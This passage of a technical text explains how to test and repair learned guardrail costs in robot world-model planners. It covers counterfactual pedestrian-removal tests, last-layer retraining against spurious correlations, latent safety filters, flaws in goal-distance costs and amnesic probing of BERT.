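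The safety encoder's filter is much more useful, since the ball reaches as many goals with it as with no filter. It also allows more wall collisions than the other filters, probably in part because the ball keeps moving. The conformal limit doesn't apply directly to any of these runs, because the calibration used random actions, not the planner's.

The study covers one maze and one world model, with a single training run for each of the two larger latents. The safety encoder also differs from the other encoders in architecture and latent size, so separate training may not be the only reason it succeeded. All the encoders and classifiers were trained on an earlier version of the labels that missed collisions during the pushes, although the tests used corrected labels. These limitations cast little doubt on the finding that this planner's latent leaves out the block, but they make it hard to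 say how often other world models will do the same.

### The same test with people

To test a guardrail cost, an engineer can keep the scene, the robot's pose and its planned actions the same and record the camera images once with a person in the way and once without. The guardrail's response to the person is

ΔG = (Guard(z₁) + … + Guard(zₙ)) with the person − (Guard(z₁) + … + Guard(zₙ)) without

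where z₁ to zₙ are the latents that the world model predicts for the plan. A positive ΔG means that the cost rises when the person is there. In the earlier delivery example, λΔG has to exceed 4 to change the robot's route.

Some pairs should show a person in the plan's path, and others a person well clear of it. If ΔG is the same for both, the cost responds to whether a person is in view, not to whether the plan would hit them. Replacing the person with a box of similar size would show whether the cost responds to people in particular or to any obstacle, though either response might protect people.

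Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Leaderboard*, ran a similar test on six driving policies, which plan a path from camera images and other sensor data. They erased a pedestrian from real images and compared the paths planned before and after. In 787 cases, the path planned without the pedestrian would have come within a metre of them. When the pedestrian was in view, the policy clearly avoided them in only 15 of these cases (1.9%), moving its path by at least half a metre and increasing its average distance from them by at least half a metre.

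Most of the original images came from a stationary car, so the researchers told the policies that it was moving at 4 or 8 metres per second. For policies that also receive earlier images, the stated speed may have conflicted with the images. But the result was similar at the recorded speeds, with one clear avoidance in 53 cases.

Yang and colleagues also show why the direction of a response matters. One policy, SimLingo, moved its path in more scenes than the other five combined, but it moved towards the pedestrian in 32 scenes and away in 13. When they darkened the images to look like night, which should not change the correct path, every policy's path moved at least twice as far as when they removed the pedestrian. A guardrail test needs an irrelevant change like this for comparison, because a ΔG of 0.5 means little if dimming the lights changes the cost by 2.

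The number of pairs needed depends on the question. A few dozen images were enough to show that the lighting mattered more than the pedestrian. Yang and colleagues estimate that they would usually need hundreds to tell whether a policy responds to danger.

ΔG tests the encoder, the world model and the cost head together. A value close to zero doesn't show which of them failed, but comparing the latents can. If the encoded images with and without the person have nearly the same latent, as in the maze, the encoder has dropped the person. If these latents differ but the predicted ones don't, the world model has dropped the person. If the predicted latents differ clearly but the cost stays the same, the cost head doesn't use the difference, as happened with agent A in the thousand frames.

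Distances between latents need careful interpretation, because a large one may come from the person's shadow and a small one may be enough for a head that has learned to use it. When the distance is small but not negligible, training a new head on the same latents is a useful further check.

### When the images are edited

In the simulator, the block is the only difference between two scenes. Edited photographs are less exact. If an editing program erases a person but leaves their shadow, the cost may stay high and the guardrail will seem not to respond to the person. A strange-looking patch can make the guardrail seem to respond to the person when it doesn't.

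Yang and colleagues measured both problems. An independent detector found the pedestrian in every original image and in 8.5% of the edited ones. When the researchers placed similar patches on empty road, the paths moved 5% to 17% as far as when they removed a pedestrian.

Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, compared three programs for removing objects from images. Five people rated the results, and the best program averaged 4.61 out of 5, against 3.65 and 3.40 for the others. It can also remove shadows, reflections and glare outside the object's outline. The researchers still checked each result by eye and rejected flawed ones, such as images where a car was gone but the red glow of its tail lights remained.

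The person also has to disappear from every image the encoder receives, including earlier frames and other cameras. Manalu and colleagues edited all the camera views that showed the object, while Yang and colleagues used only scenes in which the pedestrian appeared in the front camera alone. If the test compares the plans a planner chooses, instead of the costs of one fixed plan, both searches should use the same random seed, because otherwise the plans may differ by chance.

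Editing can also add people to a scene. In one test from *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (2025), the instruction was "Quick, grab the red block!" and a video model predicted that the robot's gripper would touch a human hand. The researchers recreated their edited scenes with real props and saw the unsafe behaviour there too. To test a guardrail, engineers could recreate some of the edited pairs with a dummy in front of the real robot and check whether ΔG stays about the same.

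## A classifier that ignores a feature it has learned

The maze robot's encoder had dropped the block, so no cost head could have responded to it. In other cases, the encoder keeps a feature but the head gives it too little weight. In a well-known example, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) found in *Last Layer Re-Training Is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* that a bird classifier had learned to tell birds apart but often relied on the background anyway. They argued that the main fault was in the last layer, the head, which takes a weighted sum of the latent's numbers, rather than in the encoder, which many researchers had blamed for such failures.

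### Birds on the wrong background

Each image in Waterbirds shows a bird cut out of one photograph and pasted onto a land or water background from another. The classifier has to tell waterbirds from landbirds. The background matches the bird in two large groups of training images (3,498 and 1,057) and conflicts with it in two small groups (184 and 56). A classifier that used only the background would therefore be right on 95% of the training images, just as the place alone predicts a person in 95% of the delivery robot's 1,000 frames.

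Kirichenko and colleagues took a ResNet-50, an image network already trained on ImageNet, and trained it further on several versions of this data. They then tested each network on ordinary Waterbirds images and on the same birds against a plain grey background.

| Training images | Worst group, ordinary test images | Worst group, birds on grey |
|---|---|---|
| background matches the bird half the time | 91.9% | 94.7% |
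| background matches in 95% of images | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| background always matches | 38.4% | 94% |
| birds on grey only | 75.2% | 95.5% |

The network trained only on images with matching backgrounds was less accurate than chance on its worst group. When the background was removed, it was right 94% of the time, so it could tell the birds apart.

The network in the last row could not have learned to associate birds with backgrounds, yet it lost 20 points when backgrounds appeared, so an unfamiliar background can hurt performance by itself. But this doesn't explain the difference between 91.9% and 38.4%, since both of those networks trained on images with backgrounds.

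The researchers also found that the head's score for an image is close to the sum of its scores for the bird alone and the background alone. Suppose a waterbird adds 2 to the score and a landbird subtracts 2, while water adds 3 and land subtracts 3, and a positive total means "waterbird". A waterbird then scores 5 on water, 2 on grey and −1 on land, so the classifier mislabels it on land.

Strictly speaking, this head does use the bird, because swapping the bird changes the score by 4 on any background. But that change is too small to alter the answer when there is a background. A guardrail cost has the same weakness if it rises too little to change the robot's route.

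### Networks that score zero

The bird classifier had already learned from ImageNet, which contains many kinds of bird. To remove that advantage, Kirichenko and colleagues trained small networks from scratch on Dominoes, a set of images with two halves. The top half shows a handwritten 0 or 1. The bottom half is harder to recognise, and shows a 7 or a 9 in one version, a coat or a dress in another, and a car or a truck in the third. The correct label depends only on the bottom half, but the top half matches it in 95%, 99% or 100% of the training images.

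When the halves always matched, the networks relied entirely on the top digit and scored 0% on their worst group. The researchers then froze each encoder and trained a linear probe to classify the bottom half, using images in which all four combinations were equally common. When the halves had matched in 95% or 99% of the network's training images, the probe was nearly as accurate as a network trained on bottom halves alone. Even at 100%, it distinguished 7s from 9s and coats from dresses with high accuracy. It failed only on cars and trucks at that level, where the two halves differed most in difficulty.

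A baseline in the paper's appendix makes the results at 100% less impressive. The researchers trained encoders on only the top digits, then probed them for the bottom half. These probes reached 92.5% for 7s and 9s, 92.1% for clothes and 61.4% for vehicles. The networks trained on both halves did clearly better only for 7s and 9s, at 99%. So the network may have learned nothing specific to clothes; features that separate 0s from 1s may also happen to separate coats from dresses. But how the information got into the latent doesn't matter to someone who wants to build a better head.

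Training the probe on balanced images matters because the original images would have favored relying on the top digit, as they did when the head was trained.

### Replacing the last layer

The remedy, which Kirichenko and colleagues call deep feature reweighting, replaces only the head:

1. Train the whole network on the skewed data in the usual way.
2. Discard the head and freeze the encoder.
3. Take labelled images that the network hasn't trained on. Keep every image from the smallest group and draw the same number at random from each of the others.
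4. Encode these images and rescale each number in the latent to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1.
5. Fit a new head to these latents.
6. Repeat the fit ten times with different random draws, and average the weights.

The new head is a logistic regression. It chooses weights w to minimise

average of −log p(correct label) + c · Σₖ |wₖ|

where p is the probability the head gives to a label and c sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty drives the weights of unhelpful numbers to exactly zero, which is useful because a ResNet-50 latent has 2,048 numbers and the balanced set is small.

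On Waterbirds, this raised worst-group accuracy from 74.9% to 92.9%, but average accuracy fell from 98.1% to 94.2% because the background helps on typical images. Group DRO, a leading method that needs a background label for every training image, reached a worst-group accuracy of 91.4%. On CelebA, where the task is to recognise blond hair and only 1% of the training images show blond men, worst-group accuracy rose from 46.9% to 88.3%.

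The new head is a linear probe for the type of bird, and it replaces the old head. The classifier's decisions are now as accurate as the probe because the probe makes them.

When the researchers retrained all the layers from scratch on the small balanced set, worst-group accuracy was only 35.6%. A balanced set can be large enough to train a new head but too small to train a new encoder.

### Why training favours the easier cue

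The robot's 1,000 frames show how learning an easy cue can hinder learning a harder one. Suppose a network starts by giving every frame a 50% probability of containing a person. Training changes its weights in proportion to the error on each frame, which is 1 minus the probability the network gives the correct label. At first these errors add up to 1,000 × 0.5 = 500.

Suppose it learns to recognise the place first, because that is easier, and gives 95% to whichever answer the place suggests. The error is now 0.05 on 950 frames and 0.95 on the other 50, for a total of 47.5 + 47.5 = 95. The pressure to learn what a person looks like has fallen to 19% of its original strength. In general, if the cue matches the label in a share λ of examples, the pressure falls to

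4λ(1 − λ)

of what it was. Qiu, Kuang and Goel (2024), in *Complexity Matters*, derive this factor for a simplified network. It is about 4% when λ is 99%, and zero when λ is 100%, which fits the failure on cars and trucks.

In the experiments, small networks learned an easy rule and a hard rule about strings of +1s and −1s. Even when the two rules agreed on 99% of the strings, a network with unlimited data eventually mastered the hard rule, but it still kept substantial weight on the easy one. Largely separate groups of neurons learned the two rules, and retraining the final layer worked mainly by shrinking the weights on the group for the easy rule.

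That separation isn't universal. *Identifying and Disentangling Spurious Features in Pretrained Image Representations* (Darbinyan, Harutyunyan and colleagues, 2023) ranked the numbers in several frozen latents by how strongly they depended on the bird as opposed to the background. For a ResNet-50, using only the 100 most bird-focused numbers raised the head's worst-group accuracy from 60.2% to 67.7%. For DINOv2, selecting numbers this way made the head worse. A head for DINOv2 apparently has to combine numbers so that the influence of the background cancels out.

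Kirichenko and colleagues got nearly the same result on Waterbirds when they reversed the task, so that the network had to name the background and the bird was the misleading cue. When birds and backgrounds always matched in training, worst-group accuracy was 36.1%, and it rose to 92.7% once the birds were removed. Ease therefore doesn't explain everything about Waterbirds. If two features always agree, the labels can't show which one the network was meant to learn.

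### Larger encoders

In *A²*, Rammohan, Ha and Vondrick (2026) repeated the comparison with DINOv2 encoders, which learn from images without labels. They trained one head on the skewed data and another on balanced data, using the same frozen encoder for both. The small encoder has 21 million parameters and the large one has 1.1 billion. The accuracy figures are for the worst group.

| Images | Encoder | Ordinary head | Balanced head |
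|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | small | 72.7% | 90.4% |
| Waterbirds | large | 92.8% | 96.4% |
| Spawrious (dogs, hardest version) | small | 25.0% | 49.9% |
| Spawrious (dogs, hardest version) | large | 52.4% | 73.9% |
| MetaShift (cats and dogs) | small | 56.0% | 54.5% |
| MetaShift (cats and dogs) | large | 76.8% | 74.2% |

On Waterbirds, changing the encoder helped the ordinary head about as much as balanced data had helped the original ResNet-50. The errors therefore depend on the encoder as well as the head, because the way an encoder arranges its information affects how far a head trained on skewed data will go wrong. On Spawrious, even the large encoder with a balanced head misclassified a quarter of the worst group, and on MetaShift balancing didn't help at all. This may be because balancing only removes the link to contexts in the retraining data.

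Rammohan and colleagues also tried removing the context before it reaches the encoder, by cropping each image around the regions where a small encoder's attention is highest. With the small encoder, this raised the ordinary head's score on Spawrious from 25.0% to 58.1% without background labels. However, the method assumes that the main object in the picture is the one that matters. In the paper's opening example, cropping out a man holding a rein lets the classifier recognise a cow, but a guardrail needs to keep the man.

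### Retraining a guardrail's cost head

A new cost head would repair agent A, whose latent contains the person, but engineers can't assume that every encoder has kept this information. When Kirichenko and colleagues trained the encoder from scratch on fewer than 5,000 Waterbirds images, a new head reached only 53.9%.

The harder requirement to meet is a supply of frames that break the usual pairing of person and place. In *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (2025), Hill, LaBonte and colleagues varied the ratio of small groups to large ones from 0.05 to 1, separately for training and retraining. Retraining clearly helped only when its data were better balanced than the original training data. Earlier experiments had suggested that retraining might help without better-balanced data, because they found gains from held-out data as skewed as the training data. Hill, LaBonte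 and colleagues traced those gains mostly to hidden improvements in balance.

The robot's log has 25 people in corridors for every 475 in workshops, so another month of the same log would by itself be of little use for retraining. Balancing the 1,000 frames leaves 100, 25 from each group, to fit a head that may have over a thousand weights. Collecting 300 frames of people in corridors would require logging about 12,000 frames in total.

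Some methods search for the exceptions automatically. *Towards Utilising a Range of Neural Activations for Comprehending Representational Associations* (O'Mahony, Nikolov and O'Sullivan, 2024) selects images whose scores are close to zero. This makes sense if scores add up as they do on Waterbirds, since a waterbird on land scores −1 in the earlier example and one on water scores 5. Automatic feature reweighting, one of the methods Hill and colleagues examine, instead weights each image by exp(−γp), where p is the probability the old head gave to the correct label. With γ = 4, the robot's 50 exceptions, which have p = 0.05, would carry about two thirds of the total weight despite being 5% of the frames.

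Mislabelled frames look like exceptions too. In *Freeze then Train*, Ye, Zou and Zhang (2023) flipped up to 10% of the Waterbirds labels and scored each method on whichever background it handled worse. The score for a method that gives extra weight to the first network's mistakes fell from 93.3% to 78.6%. The score for ordinary training followed by a new head fell less, from 95.0% to 87.6%.

Their explanation is that training favours whichever feature agrees with the labels more reliably. In a simplified linear model, the share of the weight that goes to the intended feature is

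α = σ²(cue) / (σ²(feature) + σ²(cue))

where each σ² is the variance of the noise between that feature and the label. If the labels are perfect, α is 1. If the intended feature has twice the noise variance of the cue, α is only a third. This could easily happen with a guardrail, because people who label video may overlook somebody half hidden behind a crate, while the place is always plain to see.

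Noisy labels can also damage the encoder. With 10% of labels flipped, Ye and colleagues found that training the encoder on Waterbirds gave a worst-group score 5.5 points lower than keeping the original ImageNet encoder. With clean labels, Kirichenko and colleagues had found that the same kind of training raised the score from 88.7% to 92.9%. Engineers who doubt their danger labels therefore have a good reason to leave the encoder unchanged and focus on a small, carefully checked set for training the head.

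Artificial examples can fill some of the gaps. Kirichenko and colleagues retrained a head on objects pasted onto random backgrounds, and it became more accurate on new combinations, even on objects in front of paintings. *Breaking Spurious Correlations via Generative Randomization and Cross-Variant Self-Supervised Learning* (2026) uses images generated from text prompts, so the prompt supplies the context label. For a delivery robot, it may be simpler to collect real examples by asking a few colleagues to stand in the corridor while the robot is parked.

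Changing the threshold takes less work than retraining, but it has a different effect. In *Calibration Beats Robust Training for Worst-Group Coverage*, Octadion, Yudistira and Nakashima (2026) had classifiers return a set of possible labels, calibrated to include the correct one 90% of the time. With an ordinary head on CLIP's latents and one threshold for all Waterbirds images, the sets included the correct label for 89% of images overall but only 51% of images in the worst group. Using a separate threshold for each group raised the worst group's coverage to 85% without retraining.

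They did so partly by returning both labels more often. In the worst group, the average set grew from 1.08 labels to 1.28. In a guardrail, this would mean more unnecessary stops. With the best retrained head, the average set had 1.16 labels, so retraining is still worthwhile even with the right thresholds.

Balancing also works only against cues the engineers have thought of. If everyone in the retraining frames is an employee in a high-visibility vest, the new head can do well on every combination of person and place by detecting vests. The cost may then stay low when a visitor without a vest walks into the corridor.

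## Good probe scores without safer planning

Balanced data can make a cost head accurate on labelled images, but a guardrail also has to keep a moving robot safe. In *Designing Latent Safety Filters using Pre-Trained Vision Models*, Tabbara, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained a failure classifier and a latent safety filter on each of five pretrained vision encoders, then compared the classifiers' scores with the number of failures when the filters ran in simulation.

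Two of the five encoders are versions of DINOv2. One joins the vectors of all the image patches into a latent of about 75,000 numbers. The other keeps only the summary token, a single vector for the whole image. The rest are ResNet-50 and two encoders meant for robots, VC-1 and R3M.

### From a failure classifier to a safety value

The failure classifier h plays the same role as ℓ in the earlier filters, with negative scores for failures and positive ones for safe images. Its training loss depends on the label:

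failure: max(0, α + h(z))

safe: max(0, α − h(z))

A failure adds nothing to the loss once its score is below −α, nor does a safe image once its score is above α. Another term controls how steeply h changes between the two.

Like V, the safety value Q(z, a) looks ahead, but it scores one particular action a, assuming that the robot acts as safely as possible afterwards. Reinforcement learning trains Q towards the target

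y = (1 − γ) · h(z) + γ · min{ h(z), maxₐ′ Q(z′, a′) }

where z′ is the next latent and γ is a little below 1. Suppose a robot's hand is moving towards a bowl that it must not touch. The classifier still returns 0.5, but the best value available at the next latent is −0.2. With γ at 0.9, the target is 0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9 × (−0.2) = −0.13, so Q should come out negative while h still rates the scene as safe. The filter overrides any action whose Q falls below a threshold.

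An encoder can therefore support an excellent h and a poor Q, because Q also has to capture what each action leads to.

### Correlations and collisions

Tabbara and colleagues scored each classifier by its correlation with the true distance to the nearest obstacle when the simulator supplied that distance. In one task, a humanoid robot has to put an apple in a bowl without its hand touching the bowl, and the simulator reports only whether the hand is touching it. For that task, they used the correlation with these yes/no labels, which limits how high a score can be. If h equalled the true distance and the distances were evenly spread, its correlation with the labels would be 0.87 if half the images showed failures, but only 0.38 if 5% did. A classifier that scores 0.5 in the humanoid task may therefore be better than one that scores 0.9 in another task, so only comparisons within a task are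 meaningful.

These are the humanoid results with fine-tuned encoders, whose weights kept changing while the classifier or the value was being trained on top of them. A violation is a time step spent in failure, and the figures are averages over 50 episodes.

| Encoder | Classifier's correlation with labels | Violations per episode | Task success |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, summary token | 0.449 | 0.42 | 44% |
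| R3M | 0.542 | 0.44 | 50% |
| VC-1 | 0.489 | 1.74 | 0% |
| DINOv2, patches | among the highest | 4.62 | 36% |
| ResNet-50 | 0.620 | 5.30 | 32% |
| no filter | – | 4.98 | 36% |

The DINOv2 patches gave one of the strongest classifiers, but their filter hardly helped. The summary token had the lowest correlation of any encoder in the table, yet its filter removed more than 90% of the violations, and the robot completed the task slightly more often than with no filter. VC-1's filter also reduced violations, but the robot never completed the task, so the low violation count is weak evidence that the filter detects danger.

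These averages have no error bars and can be unstable. If the hand rests on the bowl for 100 steps in a single episode, the average rises by 2. Averages of 0.42 and 4.62 correspond to 21 and 231 total steps of contact, a large difference that could still come from a few bad episodes. Tabbara and colleagues also fine-tuned the encoders separately for the classifier and for the value, so the correlations and the violations may come from different latents.

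Results with frozen encoders avoid this second problem. In a task where a simulated car drives to a goal among hazards, the classifier on DINOv2 patches had a correlation of 0.923, and the one on VC-1 had 0.785. Yet the car had fewer violations with the VC-1 filter than with the DINOv2 filter (53.48 against 57.70) and reached the goal more often (38% against 20%). With no filter, it had 61.06 violations and always reached the goal.

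Higher classifier scores did go with fewer violations in a simpler car task. After fine-tuning, R3M, VC-1, ResNet-50 and an encoder trained along with the world model had correlations of 0.942, 0.956, 0.966 and 0.978. Their violations fell in the same order, from 7.90 to 4.50, and all four had 98% task success. A few clear exceptions are still enough to support Tabbara and colleagues' conclusion, which is only that a strong failure classifier doesn't necessarily give an effective filter on the same encoder.

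They suspect that the patches' 75,000 numbers, many of them redundant, dilute the information that matters for safety and make Q hard to learn with a fixed model size and amount of data. They also suggest that DINOv2 represents distance well because its training images came partly from depth-estimation datasets. They didn't test either idea.

Another result suggests that the patches did contain enough information. A second version of the filter checks the best value available at the predicted next latent instead of applying Q to the current one. With frozen encoders, this reduced the patch filter's violations in the humanoid task from 3.52 to 1.86, below the summary token's 3.64. For R3M it raised violations from 1.88 to 8.14, apparently because the world model predicts R3M's latents badly. A frozen encoder has the same classifier score whichever filter is used, so an engineer can't use the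 score to predict which filter will work.

The shape of the classifier's output also matters, but accuracy doesn't measure it. Suppose one classifier returns the distance to danger in metres, and another returns 1 outside the danger zone and −1 inside it. They are equally accurate, but the second gives the same score at 2 metres as at 2 centimetres. In *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function*, Nakamura, Bishop and colleagues (2025) prove that the limit on the safety value's steepness grows in proportion to the classifier's steepness, so they penalise steep slopes. They also found that a value trained only on a safety policy's data is inaccurate for the actions the filter has to judge, so they train it on the robot's usual actions as well. With both changes, the robot completed its task twice as often as with earlier filters that switch abruptly to a safe action.

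### What an occlusion map can prove

Tabbara and colleagues made occlusion maps to see which parts of an image influenced their filters. They moved a black or white square patch across the whole image and recorded how much the safety value changed at each position. If covering an obstacle raises the value, the filter rates the scene as safer without it. In their example from the car task with hazards, only the filters on the summary token and on VC-1 focused on the cube directly ahead.

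An occlusion map shows how the safety value changes when parts of the image are covered, so, unlike a probe score, it is evidence about the value itself. If the value rises when a white patch covers the cube, the value depends on those pixels in that image. But the filter may be responding to the cube's colour or shadow, or to the unfamiliar patch. Covering an equal area of empty floor would help to rule out a response to the patch.

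A blank map is harder to interpret. Suppose the value is −1 whenever the top or the front of a cube is visible, and 1 otherwise. When both are visible, a patch that covers only one at a time leaves the value at −1, so the map is blank even though the value depends entirely on the cube.

A convincing map doesn't guarantee a better filter either. After fine-tuning, the filter on ResNet-50 had 19.74 violations per episode in this car task, about as many as the filter on VC-1 (19.40) and far fewer than the filter on the summary token (30.68).

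### When the cost is a distance between latents

Many studies from 2026 find a similar gap in the other part of a planner's objective, the task cost. In LeWorldModel and related planners, this cost is the squared distance between the predicted final latent and the latent of a goal image:

Task(ẑ) = ‖ẑ − z_goal‖²

Nobody trains this cost to respond to particular features. Each feature counts only as much as it moves the latent.

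Suppose a delivery robot's latent has two numbers. The first is the robot's position along a corridor in metres, and the second is 0.1 if it is carrying a parcel and 0 if it isn't. The goal latent is (8, 0.1). One plan drops the parcel and ends at (8, 0), while another keeps the parcel but stops half a metre short, at (7.5, 0.1). Their squared distances from the goal are 0.01 and 0.25, so the planner drops the parcel. A linear probe with a threshold of 0.05 would still detect the parcel every time.

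Multiplying the second number by ten throughout, and adjusting the world model to match, changes the distances to 1 and 0.25, so the planner keeps the parcel. The probe is perfect in both cases, and the world model can be too. *Reinforced Planning with Latent World Models* (2026) proves more generally that if the directions from a state to two goals are linearly independent, there are two equally exact latent spaces, each with a different goal nearer. Accurate prediction therefore can't guarantee that latent distance is a good cost.

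A feature can also have little influence on the distance between latents without being small. If the 192 numbers in LeWorldModel's latent varied independently and by equal amounts, a feature confined to two of them would contribute only about 1% of the average squared distance. *Latent Projection for Latent Planning* (2026) measures distance only along selected directions, which can reduce this problem. According to the paper, this method can't restore information missing from the latent or correct the world model's predictions.

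### Goals on the far side of a wall

In *The Objective Is the Bottleneck*, Singh (2026) tested LeWorldModel in TwoRoom, a simulation in which a dot has to pass through a doorway to reach a goal in another room. A linear probe could read the dot's position from the model's latent with an R² of 0.992. But the planning cost, the squared latent distance to the goal, stopped rising when the dot was about 80 units from the goal and began to fall beyond about 120 units. A planner that minimises this cost can therefore move the dot away from a distant goal. In 26 of 37 failed attempts, the dot finished farther from the goal than it had started.

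Singh then replaced the cost and left the encoder and world model unchanged. One replacement measured the distance between positions that the linear probe had decoded. Another was a small network trained to predict how many steps apart two recorded images were. The planner had 50 attempts with each cost to reach goals 100 steps away.

| Cost | Correlation with true distance | Extra cost for crossing the wall | Goals reached |
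|---|---|---|---|
| squared latent distance | 0.43 | −4% | 26% |
| distance between decoded positions | 0.99 | 0% | 88% |
| predicted number of steps | 0.82 | 24% | 98% |

The wall column compares pairs of points that are equally far apart in a straight line. The step predictor measures straight-line distance less accurately than the probe, but it reflects that going through the doorway takes longer. Its lead over the probe is only five attempts and may be due to chance, but both costs clearly beat latent distance.

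On LeWorldModel's officially released weights, planning with the probe's cost reached 70% of the goals, compared with 34% for the step predictor and 14% for latent distance. The world model's predictions were less accurate with these weights, and the step predictor performed poorly on them even after training on predicted latents. Singh tested one environment, with a single training run for each set of weights.

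*Latent World Models Should Plan with Distances Along the Latent Manifold* (You, Tao and colleagues, 2026) offers a geometric explanation, proposing that the latents lie near a curved surface. The tips of a horseshoe, for example, might be 1 unit apart in a straight line but 10 units apart along the curve. A planner at one tip with its goal at the other would have a low cost despite having 10 units still to travel. The paper's maps of the cost in TwoRoom show such false low points far from the goal, and in every failed attempt the dot had become stuck in one region.

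Their remedy links each latent in a sample of training images to its nearest neighbours and uses the length of the shortest route through these links as the new cost. For goals 75 steps away, success rose from 27% to 95%. To check that the original cost was at fault, they replaced the world model with the simulator, so that every prediction was exact. On 100 start-goal pairs, planning then succeeded in 19% of cases with straight-line latent distance and 100% with the new cost.

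With the new cost, success rose only from 13% to 28% on PushT, a task in which a disc must push a T-shaped block to a distant goal. You et al. suggest that contact is part of the difficulty. A gripper a few millimetres from a cube may have nearly the same latent as one holding it, although only the second can lift the cube.

In *Learning Latent Goal Costs for Visual World-Model Planning with an Expanding Curriculum*, Mylonas and Spyropoulos (2026) instead train a small adapter that transforms the latents before the planner compares them. The adapter learns mainly from the order of images along successful routes, since later images are usually closer to the goal. With the encoder and world model frozen, success rose from 54% to 98% in a two-room task and from 82% to 96% in a maze.

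Changing the latent can also help. Shen, Liu and colleagues (2026) found in *LiND-JEPA* that latent distance flattened out far from the goal in three earlier models. They split the latent into two parts, one of which follows simple linear dynamics. Average success on distant goals rose to 69.5%, from 42.3% with LeWorldModel, but success on PushT fell from 16% to 11%.

### Better probes, uncertain gains

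A poor probe score can correctly predict that planning will fail. In *Keeping JEPA World Models Plannable When Little of the Frame Moves*, Strohm, Wagner and colleagues (2026) trained LeWorldModel on scenes in which a small disc pushes small objects. A probe for the disc's position was off by 163 pixels on average, about the same error as always guessing the mean position. The planner's cost varied by about 0.1% across random action sequences, and only 3 of 1,200 trials succeeded.

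They then trained the model to infer its actions from the latents as well, much as in the maze. The probe's error fell to 8.5 pixels, the cost varied by 14%, and success rose to 35%. In the maze, such training hadn't preserved information about the immovable block, but here the robot controlled the disc and could push the objects with it.

Strohm and colleagues also measured how much the predicted latent changed when the action changed. Of the 28 versions they trained, all those below a certain sensitivity failed. Above it, success rates ranged from 1% to 83%, so sensitivity to actions was necessary but not sufficient.

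Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Intrinsic Dynamics in Latent World Models*, compared two ways of adding such a loss on PushT. A probe read actions from the change in the latent with an R² of 0.850 for one encoder and 0.846 for the other, but planning succeeded in 65.8% and 77.2% of trials respectively. The probe scores are nearly equal, and the lower success rate varied by 14.7 points between training runs, so this isn't strong evidence that better probe scores go with worse planning. The result is still consistent with the paper's conclusion that readable actions alone can't determine planning performance. A large difference in probe scores was more informative, since without the added loss, actions were much harder to read and planning succeeded in only 9.1% of trials.

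Hara and Suzuki (2026), in *Supervise What Decides Success*, trained LeWorldModel with an added loss to make a robot hand's position easier to read in a cube-stacking task. The median error of a linear probe fell from 3.2 cm to 0.14 cm, well within the 2 cm tolerance for success. But when they trained on the hand's position alone, planning success fell 1.3 points from a baseline of 30.1%, a change that was not statistically significant. The probe and planning results may come from models with different weights on the added loss. Success also required the cube to be in the right place, and training on both positions raised success by 5 points. With frozen V-JEPA 2, the position became easier to read but success fell.

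Replaying failed plans can locate the fault more precisely than a probe score. In *PhyLatent*, Zeng, Ren and colleagues (2026) returned a simulator to the moment of a bad decision and carried out both the chosen plan and an alternative. In one case, the chosen plan left a cube 10 cm from its goal, while the alternative left it 1.49 cm away. But when they encoded images of the actual outcomes, the worse outcome had the lower cost, 207 versus 345. These costs don't depend on the world model's predictions, so the fault was in the latent or in how the cost measured it.

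In a second case, the encoded outcomes had costs in the right order, 227 for the failed plan and 81 for the better one. The predicted latents reversed that order, with costs of 2.87 for the failed plan and 55.00 for the better one, so the error came from the world model. Zeng and colleagues then trained a model to separate physical states more clearly, which helped on average. In Reacher, where a two-jointed arm has to reach a target, success stayed at about 82% even though distances between latents matched physical differences better.

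### From goal costs to guardrails

None of these goal-cost studies tested whether robots caused less harm. They show that a cost can underuse a decodable feature, but a planner that reaches more goals isn't necessarily safer. The evidence on violations comes from Tabbara and colleagues' safety filters.

A guardrail also has an advantage over a plain distance, because its cost head can learn to give a small feature a large weight. In the parcel example, a weight of 10 would turn 0.1 into 1. But needing a large weight can still be a handicap in training. With a common penalty on the square of each weight, the penalty is 100 times as large for a weight of 10 as for a weight of 1, so training may favour a larger cue that is right almost as often. Rescaling each number before training the head, as Kirichenko and colleagues did for bird images, removes this handicap. If an engineer instead defines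 the guardrail as closeness to the latents of recorded accidents, it has the same weakness as a goal distance, because a person who barely changes the latent will barely change the cost.

Replacing a goal cost can also weaken an unchanged guardrail. In the original delivery example, the task cost was in metres, so the occupied corridor cost 2 + 30 = 32 and the detour cost 6. If a new goal cost measures the same distances in centimetres and λ stays at 10, the corridor costs 200 + 30 = 230 and the detour costs 600. The robot now takes the corridor, although the guardrail still adds 30 for the person.

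## Erasing a feature and watching the output change

Paired scenes can show whether a guardrail cost responds to a person, but some features are hard to change on their own. For example, nobody can remove the grammar from a sentence without changing its words. Language model researchers therefore tried removing features from the model's internal state. An engineer could do the same with a guardrail by removing "person" from the latent and checking whether the cost changes. This requires labelled latents but no paired scenes.

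### Removing what a linear probe can find

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, applied this idea to the language model BERT. BERT turns each word of a sentence into a vector of 768 numbers, and its final layer predicts the word from that vector. They wanted to know whether the prediction uses grammatical properties, such as the word's part of speech. To remove a property, they used a method called iterative nullspace projection:

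1. Train a linear probe to predict the property from the vectors.
2. Remove the part of each vector that the probe uses. If the probe has a single direction u of length 1, replace z with z − (u·z)u. The old probe now gives every word the same score.
3. Train a new probe on the changed vectors. It will often find another direction that still predicts the property, so remove that too.
4. Stop when a new probe does hardly better than always guessing the most common label.

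They then passed the erased vectors to BERT's unchanged final layer and counted how many words it still predicted correctly.

Any damage to the vectors could lower accuracy, so the experiment has two controls. The first removes the same number of randomly chosen directions. If accuracy falls as much, the result is not evidence that BERT uses the property. The second adds the true label back to the erased vectors and retrains the final layer. If accuracy recovers, losing the property is enough to explain the drop.

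Before any erasure, BERT predicted 94% of the words correctly. (The score is so high because BERT could see the word it had to predict.) All figures except the number of directions are percentages:

| Property | Most common label | Probe accuracy | Directions removed | Words correct after erasure | After random removal | After restoring the label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| grammatical role | 11.4 | 76.0 | 738 | 7.1 | 12.3 | 73.8 |
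| part of speech, 45 types | 13.2 | 89.5 | 585 | 12.3 | 56.5 | 92.7 |
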